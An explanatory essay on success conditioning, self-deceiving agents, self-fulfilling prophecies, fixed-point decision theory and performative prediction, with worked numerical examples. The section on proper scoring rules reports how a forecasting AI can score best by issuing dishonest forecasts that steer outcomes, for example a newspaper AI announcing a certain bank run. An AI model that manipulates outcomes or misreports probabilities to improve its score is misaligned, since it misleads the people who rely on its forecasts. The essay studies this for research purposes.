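Language model developers often use a simple form of conditioning on success. They have a model answer many questions, keep the answers that succeed, and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that if a model imitates its successes exactly, its success rate can't fall. This seems to contradict the gambling example, in which assuming success made the agent do worse.

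This happens because of how the designer defines success. Russo's guarantee covers the average payoff if the probability of success is proportional to the payoff rather than to its exponential. With a top payoff of 3, the safe act then counts as a success a third of the time, and the gamble a fifth of the time. If the two acts start with equal odds, conditioning on success raises the probability of the safe act to 63 percent. The table compares this definition with others, using the same starting odds.

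| Definition of success | Chance of choosing the safe act | Believed chance that the gamble wins | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (act at random) | 50% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Exponential of the payoff | 36% | 83% | 0.74 |
| Exponential of the payoff, world held fixed | 60% | 20% | 0.84 |
| Proportional to the payoff | 63% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Payoff of at least 1 | 83% | 100% | 0.93 |
| Payoff of at least 3 | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |

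Three of these definitions, including the two with the best average payoffs, make the agent certain that a gamble would win. An agent can therefore act well while being very wrong about its chance of winning. These conditioned beliefs do no harm if the designer copies only the agent's actions and ignores its forecasts, as in the training method that Russo studies, but they would if the agent used them to advise someone on whether to gamble.

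The last two rows also show the danger of setting the bar for success too high. Russo found the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 options. One had an average payoff of 0.9 and was very consistent, while the others averaged 0.5 and varied widely. At first, raising the payoff that counted as a success made the agent better at finding the good option. Once the required payoff was so high that only the volatile options could reach it, the agent did worse than choosing at random.

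With a suitable definition of success, the main drawback is slow progress. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. An agent that starts by choosing at random and then imitates its successes closes only 1 percent of the gap to the better option.

Language models also avoid much of the problem with luck when they write alone, because adding a word to a text has only one possible result. Luck matters again when a person or another program replies.

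A model that imitates only successes never sees the same actions fail, and one possible remedy is to train it on failures too. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) study methods that imitate successes and also make successful actions more probable relative to failed ones. They prove that, for single decisions, these methods do at least as well as imitating success if their settings are strong enough. But the paper also gives a multi-step task in which imitating success does better than these methods at any setting.

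### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent can also form false beliefs without assuming success, by treating its own actions as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

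The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize.

When the model chooses, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. In its recordings, the expert opened box 1 only when it held the prize, so the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize there. It would have made the same prediction about box 2 if it had picked that one. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew something about its location, but the model's choice is a random guess and so isn't evidence.

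Ortega and colleagues remove the error by treating the agent's own actions as interventions, which means that an action can tell the agent about its effects but not about whatever would normally have caused it. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the agent then observes, the two ways of updating are:

action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

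The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way given the hidden fact. After choosing box 1, the model still gives each box a probability of 1/2 until it opens the box and learns where the prize is.

The error can persist even when the agent gets plenty of feedback. Ortega and colleagues also simulated an agent that learned from an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert chose the best one 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the agent starts with machine 3 and loses. The loss cuts the odds that machine 3 is the best to a third of what they were. But if the agent counts its own choice as an expert's choice, it also multiplies those odds by six. Together, the two updates raise its confidence in machine 3 from 20 to 33 percent. An agent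 that treats its choice as an intervention lowers its confidence to 8 percent.

In one run, the agent that made this mistake played an inferior machine in 19 of 20 rounds, though it won only five times. In another it settled on a different inferior machine, and in a third it found the best one. When the researchers treated past actions as interventions, the agent tried more machines at first, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly playing the best one.

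Even if the gambling agent treated its actions as interventions, it would still believe it had an 83 percent chance of winning as long as it assumed success. But Ortega and colleagues see a connection between assuming success and treating actions as observations, because an agent that conditions on a goal has chosen that goal itself. If it treats the goal as an observation, its own choice can again change its beliefs about hidden facts.

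The repair also requires the agent to know what causes what. If opening a box put the prize in it, the agent would be right to expect a prize. The repair makes no difference if the agent can see everything the expert knew, for example because a label marks the box with the prize.

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model to treat its actions correctly. The model acts, and an expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The training rewards the model for having given the expert's action a high probability, but the episode continues from the action the model took. The expert must be present during training. Recordings aren't enough in general, because they don't show what would have happened if the model had done something else while the hidden fact stayed the same.

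A related problem arises when a model learns the effects of actions from recordings of other agents. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) points out that what usually follows an action can differ from what the action causes. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) address this by running a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with an action and once with a reference action, and training a model to predict the difference. In one test, this reduced errors in the model's internal predictions of effects by 28.4 percent compared with a control trained on the same data. Models trained this way from scratch became less accurate at predicting what happened next, but using the method only to fine-tune an existing model avoided this.

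### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text so far. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu. A customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos. The assistant agrees, but goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. Its earlier guess is now part of the text it predicts from, and the assistant may treat that guess as if someone who knew the menu had written it.

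*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) has since found that real models are influenced by their own mistakes. The researchers edited the history of a long task to include more or fewer errors by the model. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, although they coped better with the length of the history itself.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that even initially confident models can be misled. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, two earlier mistakes by the assistant made GPT-4.1's accuracy on each problem almost unrelated to its accuracy without them (a correlation of 0.13). The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its results depended much more on the problem itself.

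These findings fit the idea that a model treats its own output as evidence, but they don't prove it. A text with many errors usually goes on to contain more, so a good predictor should expect them, whoever wrote the text. Acting on that expectation is a mistake when the task is to give correct answers. Another possible explanation is that errors distract the model or leave it with wrong intermediate results.

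Reasoning before answering seems to help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a study in which Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Past errors led to new ones at every size, but the effect disappeared when the models used their "thinking" mode. They may just have worked out each answer afresh and relied less on what they had written before, so the result doesn't show that they had learned to treat their past output as an intervention.

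A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can tell them apart from other people's. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found signs that some models can. They had Llama-3.1-70B read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models. The version trained as an assistant was more certain of the next word when the text was its own. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, showed no such difference. Across model sizes, the effect was almost absent at around 2 billion parameters and strongest at around 70 billion.

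A model can recognise its own words and still draw the wrong conclusions from them. G. and Lindsey also found that assistant models often settle on a topic before writing the first word of an answer. Such a model can reasonably be more certain of what it will write next. But if it also became more certain that what it had written was true, it would be deluding itself. Its certainty about the next word doesn't show whether this has happened.

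## Predictions that make themselves true

A language model that has already settled on a topic can predict its next words well because it is about to write them. A forecaster who only publishes forecasts can be right for a similar reason, if the people who hear a forecast make it come true. In that case, accuracy doesn't show that the forecaster understood the situation, and any of several incompatible forecasts might have come true.

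### The run on the bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) named this pattern and illustrated it with a parable. In 1932, a rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the withdrawals make the bank insolvent.

The sociologist Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof of having been right, which Merton called a "reign of error". He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on the comet. A prediction can also make itself false. If the radio predicts a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers may avoid the bridge and prevent the jam.

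Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists in America kept black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. This left many black workers with few jobs open to them except those offered during strikes. Merton's evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking was that black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had admitted black workers.

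Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes the definition more exact by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. If the depositors had trusted the bank, it would have survived. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened. The depositors think the bank was already weak, but it was sound until they ruined it. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the reason, so Biggs doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

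A prophecy coming true doesn't by itself show whether the belief caused the outcome or merely anticipated it. According to Biggs, the strongest proof comes from experiments that change what people believe. In one kind, researchers give a painkiller openly to some patients and secretly, through a drip, to others, and the difference in relief shows how much the patients' belief contributed. Researchers can also use statistics without changing anyone's beliefs. Biggs finds this convincing for data from Michigan schools, where researchers tested whether teachers' expectations explained pupils' later performance after allowing for earlier performance. A forecaster who makes the same forecast every time and checks only whether it came true has no outcomes under a different forecast for comparison.

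### Can a public forecast be right?

If people react to forecasts, it isn't obvious that any public forecast can be correct. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason, according to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Two papers of 1954 gave a more hopeful answer. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about market prices, and Herbert Simon about election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes their shared idea as:

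p = R(P)

If P is the announced forecast, the outcome after the public reacts to it is R(P). The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, in which case P is a fixed point of R. The 1954 papers proved that at least one fixed point exists if the quantities have upper and lower limits and R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof for a single probability can be shown on a square graph, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct wherever the reaction curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The resulting probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's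 fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, extends this to forecasts of many quantities at once.

Suppose that whenever a forecaster says a share P of drivers will take the bridge, a share 1 − P does. A forecast of 70 percent leads 30 percent of drivers to take it, but a forecast of 50 percent is correct. The curve of actual share against forecast share slopes downwards, so it can meet the diagonal, where the two shares are equal, only once. But the proof also allows a rising curve to cross the diagonal several times, and then several forecasts would each be correct.

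Palacio-Vera connects the difference to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers" do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. For example, a forecaster who stays silent may be unable to tell whether depositors will run on a bank, but if the depositors trust the forecaster, publicly predicting either outcome can bring it about.

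The 1954 result also leaves the forecaster to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera notes that this requires knowing the whole reaction curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extends the question from a single market to a model of general exchange under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

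The cosmologist John Barrow objected to Simon's argument in a 1998 letter, saying that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to discrete things such as choices. A voter's choice is discrete, but a forecast can be about its probability, or about a candidate's share of a large electorate, and these can change smoothly. The objection has more force when people act on a cutoff. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors decide which students need extra attention by checking whether a predicted probability is below a threshold. In an extreme case, an event might be certain if the announced probability is below a half and impossible otherwise, so no single forecast of it can be correct.

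Perdomo proves that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. The forecaster makes a long series of predictions, corrects its prediction rule as the outcomes come in, and then picks at random from all the rules it has used. Its forecasts then match the outcomes on average, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. The method works even if the reaction curve has jumps and the forecaster doesn't know the curve in advance.

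Forecasts can match outcomes on average and still give little information about whether an event will happen. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower if the forecast is above 0.5. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and 0.5001 sees the event happen 51 percent of the time after the first forecast and 49.01 percent after the second. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.005 percent. A forecast of either 0 or 1 would be wrong only one time in a hundred. By squared error, the forecaster who matches the average does about as badly as possible.

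### Attracting and repelling points

When several forecasts would be correct, their stability matters too. Imagine a small bank with three large depositors. Each hears the announced probability p that the bank will fail and independently withdraws with that same probability. The bank fails if at least two of them withdraw, so its chance of failing is:

R(p) = 3p² · (1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

Setting this equal to p gives three fixed points: 0, 0.5 and 1. A forecaster who announces any of them will be right.

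Now suppose the forecaster covers a great many such banks. Each month the forecaster announces one figure for all of them, counts how many fail, and announces the proportion that failed as the next month's figure for a new group of similar banks.

| Month | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.500 | 0.716 |
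| 4 | 0.197 | 0.500 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.500 | 0.899 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.500 | 0.972 |

The forecasts move away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1. The slope of the curve at 0.5 is 1.5, so a small deviation from 0.5 grows by half each month, and a forecast that starts at 0.501 is more than 0.1 away from 0.5 after about a dozen revisions. At 0 and 1 the slope is 0, so small deviations almost vanish. This makes 0.5 a **repelling** fixed point and 0 and 1 **attracting** ones.

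At every step, this forecaster corrected the forecast to fit what happened, as good forecasters should. But a forecaster who starts at 0.6 ends up correctly predicting that nearly every bank will fail, while one who starts at 0.4 ends up correctly predicting that hardly any will.

### Which true belief to hold

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case in which every degree of belief is a fixed point. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he leaps believing to degree x that he will succeed, his chance of success is exactly x. Any degree of belief would therefore match his chance of success, which leaves open what he should believe.

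Bob can't use evidence to choose what to believe, because whatever he believes will match his chances. Trying to be accurate helps only a little. His expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at both 0 and 1, so he would be most accurate if he were certain, and equally accurate whether he was certain of success or of failure. In one theory that Greaves considers, a person keeps adjusting a belief to improve its expected accuracy until there's no reason to adjust it further. Under that theory, Bob could hold any belief at all. The obvious reason to prefer 1 is that he wants to reach the other side, but that reason comes from a desire, as it did for William James's climber.

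Another of Greaves's cases shows why it would be dangerous to let people believe whatever has the best effects. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague can predict her beliefs, and the more confident he expects her to be of his guilt, the more likely he is to have tampered with a set of files she will read, so that she can't tell which statements in them are true. Suppose he tampers with the files if he predicts she will be certain he is guilty, and leaves them alone if he predicts she will be certain he is innocent. If Charlie believes the evidence, she is right about him but can only assign each statement in the files a probability of 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per statement. If she believes he is innocent, she has an error of 1 about him and none about the files. With five or more statements, the false belief makes her more accurate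 overall.

Most people would say that Charlie should believe the evidence anyway. Cases like hers are awkward for philosophers who hold that accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs and use decision theory to work out how best to achieve it. Konek and Levinstein defend this approach in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, a reply to Greaves.

Bob's confidence makes itself true, whereas Charlie's belief in her colleague's innocence stays false and only makes some of her other beliefs more accurate. A rule that permits only fixed points would therefore allow Bob's confidence but not Charlie's denial of the theft.

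### Actions as beliefs that come true

The AI researcher Abram Demski set out a decision theory based on such a rule in 2023, crediting much of it to Scott Garrabrant. An ordinary agent starts with a probability distribution. An agent that follows **fixed-point decision theory** starts with a function b. For any distribution p that the agent might adopt, b(p) is the distribution that would then be accurate. If beliefs about something have no effect on it, as with Halley's comet, b gives the same answer for every p. The agent then chooses p under two constraints:

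1. The epistemic constraint is that b(p) = p, so the agent may adopt only beliefs that will be accurate once it has them.
2. The instrumental constraint is that, among those beliefs, the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

If the forecaster of the three-depositor banks followed this theory and wanted them to survive, the epistemic constraint would allow only forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the instrumental constraint would select 0. Demski requires b to be continuous so that there is always a fixed point to choose.

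Defenders of the theory argue that an agent can't adopt an inaccurate belief for its good effects, because an agent that adopts p for what will then happen already expects b(p), and so really believes b(p). This seems right for beliefs but doesn't cover announcements, since a forecaster can say one thing and believe another.

The theory can also cover ordinary actions. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to switch on whenever the robot assigns a probability above 3/4 to the motor being on. The robot can then be right whether it confidently expects the motor to be on or off, so it controls the motor by adopting the belief with better consequences. This resembles Velleman's account of intentions as beliefs that make themselves true. The agent needs no built-in list of actions, because anything in the world that depends on its probabilities counts as an action, including the state of a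 motor or the behavior of a crowd of depositors.

The theory also avoids the distortion in the cold room, because the agent uses its preferences only to choose between beliefs that would each be true if held. An agent whose heater has failed can't make the room warm by expecting warmth, so the belief that the room is warm isn't a fixed point, and the epistemic constraint rules it out.

### What such an agent can't learn

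All this assumes that the agent knows b. If engineers haven't told a robot how its motor responds, the robot has to find out, and Demski doubts that it always can. It sees only what happens after the belief it adopted, so it never observes the probability that a different belief would have produced.

Demski's example of the problem needs two hypotheses, and the three-depositor banks can supply the numbers. The true hypothesis is the curve 3p² − 2p³. The false one holds that the chance of failure is always halfway between the announced probability and 1:

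F(p) = p/2 + 1/2

An agent that considers two hypotheses equally likely uses their average as its function b. The average has only one fixed point, at p = 1, so the agent must predict that the banks will fail. Depositors hear this and withdraw their money, which makes the banks fail. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so the outcome gives the agent no reason to favor either one, and it never discovers that a forecast of 0 would also have come true.

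The false hypothesis can do this only if the agent gives it a fairly large share of its confidence, in this case more than 20 percent. With a share of 10 percent, the average has another fixed point at about 0.064. An agent that wants the banks to survive announces this figure and finds that only about 1 percent of them fail, compared with the 53 percent predicted by the false hypothesis, so it soon abandons that hypothesis.

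The same weakness affects organisations that use betting markets to choose their policies. Someone who dislikes a policy can bet heavily that it would be a disaster. If the bet leads the organisation to reject the policy, nobody finds out whether the bet was right, and the bettor gets the money back.

A critic replied to Demski that every learner has such blind spots. If doing a handstand under a full moon would bring about utopia, nobody will find out, because nobody has a reason to try it. Demski accepted the comparison. But a person could try the handstand while expecting nothing to happen, whereas an agent under the epistemic constraint can't adopt a forecast of 0 as an experiment, because it may adopt only beliefs it already expects to be accurate. The critic answered that evidence from nearby forecasts could still lead the agent towards a fixed point it hadn't recognised.

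Whether nearby evidence helps depends on the type of fixed point. If the announced probability is 0.1, about 2.8 percent of the banks fail, so hypotheses that were pulling the forecast towards 0 gain credibility. If it is 0.55, about 57 percent fail, so hypotheses that were pulling the forecast back towards 0.5 lose credibility, even though 0.5 is a fixed point. Demski concludes that an agent can probably learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones. This would be a serious limitation whenever the best outcome is a repelling fixed point and a terrible one is attracting.

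### Leaning towards success

Active inference suggests a remedy, since its agents' predictions are often biased towards what they want. Demski considers two places to put such a bias.

The actuator is the part that turns a prediction into movement. If a motor switches on with exactly the probability the robot predicts, then every prediction is a fixed point, as with Bob's leap, and none attracts or repels nearby predictions. Suppose instead that the motor shifts the robot's probability towards the better outcome and acts on the result. Then the only fixed point is predicting the best action, and it attracts other predictions. But this motor needs information about which outcome is better. Demski points out that a motor with that information might as well use the robot's beliefs to select the best action itself, which is ordinary decision theory with the decision moved into the motor.

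The bias can also affect the predictions. Demski imagines a news network that reports expert forecasts of bank runs. The network knows that its reports can cause runs, so it reports only forecasts it believes will prove accurate. If several qualify, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. But the actual number is on average 5 percent higher than the forecast. If the network forecasts 20 runs one week, there are about 21. It honestly corrects its next forecast to 21, and there are about 22. At this rate the number of runs doubles in about 15 weeks.

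The executives tell reporters to cut each forecast by 10 percent. This works if viewers take the new figures at face value. An honest forecast of 20 becomes 18, about 19 runs follow, and the number then falls by 5.5 percent a week. But the published figures are now always too low, so they are no longer probabilities or expectations in the usual sense. Viewers may also notice the bias and correct for it, in which case runs increase as before and the network has made its forecasts less accurate without any benefit.

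Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, questions whether a remedy is necessary, since an agent that can learn only attracting fixed points may still learn what it controls. Kosoy sketches an agent that watches two switches. One responds to the agent's predictions and the other is a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The switch it controls exaggerates its predictions:

R(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 · ∛(2x − 1)

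For example, a prediction of 60 percent makes this switch come up "on" 79 percent of the time. If the agent initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, one of its attracting fixed points is a prediction of about 68 percent for each switch. The first switch, which it controls, then comes up "on" about 85 percent of the time, and the coin-flip switch 50 percent. After enough trials the agent can tell them apart, and its growing confidence gives it almost complete control of the first switch. If the formula used the cube instead of the cube root, the first switch would damp the agent's predictions, and the agent would start with only one fixed point, at 50 percent for both switches.

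Kosoy's sketch is persuasive for robots, because an engineer can usually build a motor that exaggerates predictions, making both "on" and "off" attracting fixed points. The news network can't redesign its viewers. If their reactions make a week without bank runs a repelling fixed point, an honest forecaster who learns from each week's results will make forecasts that keep moving away from it.

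## What accuracy rewards when predictions change outcomes

The news network wanted both accurate forecasts and fewer bank runs, but many forecasters work only for a score. Employers judge analysts by their past errors, and engineers train a prediction program by adjusting it until its errors are small. A well-designed score rewards honest forecasts if nobody reacts to them. When people do react, the forecaster can also improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict, and the forecast with the best expected score may be false.

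### Paying for honesty

Under a **proper scoring rule**, nobody can expect to do better than by reporting their true probability, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the average score for reporting a probability p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if, for every p and q:

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q)

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true probability is always the only way to get the best expected score. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who thinks rain is 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.21 from forecasting 0.7, 0.22 from forecasting 0.6 and 0.30 from forecasting 1.

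Now suppose that a theatre critic announces the probability p that a new play will sell out. Readers book seats or stay away accordingly, so the probability of selling out becomes:

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

The only fixed point is 0.5. To find the announcement with the best Brier score, it helps to split the expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is larger when the event's probability is closer to one half. The second part measures how far the reported probability is from the true probability.

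| Announced probability | Actual probability | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from misreporting | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.238 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

The honest forecast has the highest expected loss. The critic minimizes expected loss by predicting either a certain flop or a certain hit, and either prediction will be wrong one time in five. Because the two extremes score equally well, a critic who dislikes the playwright can predict a flop without increasing the expected loss.

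The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, penalizes false certainty without limit, so announcing 0 or 1 is never the best choice here. But it still doesn't reward honesty. The critic scores best by announcing about 0.16 or 0.84, and after an announcement of 0.84 the play sells out only 70 percent of the time.

### How far the best forecast can stray

The critic's situation is not rare. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, the world can react to forecasts in ways that make the only honest forecast score worse than a dishonest one. This is true even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. The paper also shows that if the reaction is smooth and drawn at random from a wide range of possibilities, the probability is zero that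 the best-scoring forecast is both honest and strictly between 0 and 1.

The reason is that, under the Brier score, a misreport of size d adds only d² to the expected loss, while the resulting change in the outcome's probability can reduce the loss by an amount roughly proportional to d. For small d, the reduction is larger. Suppose the critic has less influence and the probability of selling out is 0.32 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast. The honest forecast is 0.40, but the best-scoring one is 0.367, after which the play sells out 39.3 percent of the time. This misreport lowers the expected loss only from 0.2400 to 0.2393. One exception is an honest forecast of exactly 0.5 under a weak reaction, because a small shift away from even odds hardly makes the event more predictable.

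Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. For the Brier score and two outcomes, the limit is:

|p − q| ≤ L · |p − 0.5|

L is the largest change in the actual probability per unit of change in the forecast. When L is 0.2, the critic's error of 2.7 percentage points equals the limit. In the first example, L is 0.6, the limit is 30 points and the error is 20. In simulations with straight-line reactions, the largest errors reached the limit for slopes up to 0.5, and at 0.5 the report can be off by 25 points. The errors shrank with steeper slopes because a forecast must stay between 0 and 1.

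They then generated random reactions for events with five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them. The distance between the reported and actual distributions, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The error depended more on where the honest forecast lay than on how strongly the world reacted. Because these reactions were artificial, we can't use the figures to estimate how inaccurate a stock market forecast would be, but they show that the errors needn't be tiny.

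A scoring incentive can also favour a bad outcome. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI system announces the probability p of a bank run, and the actual probability is:

q = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The AI system can honestly announce a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run, but it minimises its expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. The run then happens 94.6 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.054. Its best announcement that leaves the bank likely to survive is about 3 percent, with an expected loss of 0.078. The score therefore favours a forecast that will probably ruin the bank, even though nobody gave the system a preference about banks.

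If a forecast's influence on a two-outcome event is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the report with the highest expected score as close to honest as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general for events with three or more outcomes.

### Stable and optimal models

The critic's honest forecast and best-scoring forecast correspond to two concepts in **performative prediction**, a field that Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt founded in 2020. Their framework covers any prediction model, including those that make different predictions for different people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts which customers will default. Customers may change their payment habits to look safer, and those with a poor rating may have to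 pay higher interest, which makes default more likely.

The framework represents all such reactions by a **distribution map**, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from D. The model's **performative risk** is its average loss on the data that it causes:

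PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would do better on those data. It is **performatively optimal** if no other model would have a lower performative risk. For every alternative model θ′:

stable: Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ))

optimal: Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′))

The definitions differ only in which data they use to judge an alternative forecast. In the first theatre example, 0.5 is stable because half of such plays sell out when the critic announces 0.5, and no other number fits those results better. The forecasts 0 and 1 are optimal because announcing either one would produce results that are easier to predict.

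Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. An engineer can retrain a model on the data it has caused and see whether the model changes. To check optimality, the engineer must also know what every other model would have caused, and can't learn this from data collected under a single model.

They generally prefer the optimal model because it has the lowest loss. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer a stable forecast because it is honest and nobody has selected it for its effect on the world. The disagreement depends on what people use the model for. A school that predicts which pupils will drop out wants its predictions to change what happens, and can choose a loss that counts dropouts as well as errors. A reader who relies on the critic to decide whether to book early needs the announced probability to be true.

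### When retraining settles down

Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining. They collect new data, fit a new model, put it into use and repeat. The founding result of the field is that this process converges to a single stable model if:

ρ = εβ / γ < 1

The sensitivity ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the previous round did. The result also requires the loss to be smooth and curved in this way for every possible data point.

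With the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, so in the first theatre example ρ is the slope of the reaction, 0.6. A critic who starts by announcing 0 finds that 20 percent of plays sell out, and so announces 0.2. The next announcements are 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435, and the distance to 0.5 shrinks by 40 percent each time. Retraining makes the critic more honest but worsens the score, as the expected loss rises from 0.200 to 0.232 and then 0.244.

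A second theorem limits the distance between the stable and optimal models when sensitivity is low. In the theatre example it allows a gap of up to 0.6, and the actual gap is 0.5, so the guarantee offers little reassurance. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise that stable models can be far from optimal, and identify conditions under which performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, which makes its lowest point easier to find. A convex loss isn't enough to make performative risk convex. The Brier score is convex, but the critic's performative risk is dome-shaped, with its highest point at the honest forecast.

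### When predictions have a strong influence

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists don't expect a fast method for that problem. The difficulty remains even with squared error and data that shift linearly, so better retraining methods won't remove it.

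Sometimes no model is stable. For example, if an event is certain when its announced probability is below a half and impossible otherwise, retraining alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever. Researchers found that pupils' chance of graduating from Wisconsin's public schools also changed abruptly at a threshold, the predicted score below which schools offered help.

Perdomo's remedy, choosing at random among past prediction rules, works for predictions that affect only the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends it to predictions that also change how people behave before the forecaster assesses them, without restricting how they react. It uses "no regret" algorithms, whose average loss eventually falls below, or comes arbitrarily close to, that of the best single model in hindsight. The comparison uses the data that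 the algorithm's own models caused, as stability requires. Choosing at random among all the models used so far is therefore nearly stable.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps a single model and adds a penalty for large predictions. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch a video, and shows it more prominently if the prediction is high. Suppose that a video's quality alone would earn 10 minutes, and every predicted minute adds two more:

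actual minutes = 10 + 2 × predicted minutes

If the platform starts by predicting 0 and retrains, its predictions are 10, 30, 70 and then 150 minutes. The only stable prediction is minus 10 minutes, which is meaningless. With a penalty of 4 times the squared prediction, each new prediction is a fifth of the previous actual figure, so the predictions are 2, 2.8 and then 3.12 minutes, and they settle at 3.33.

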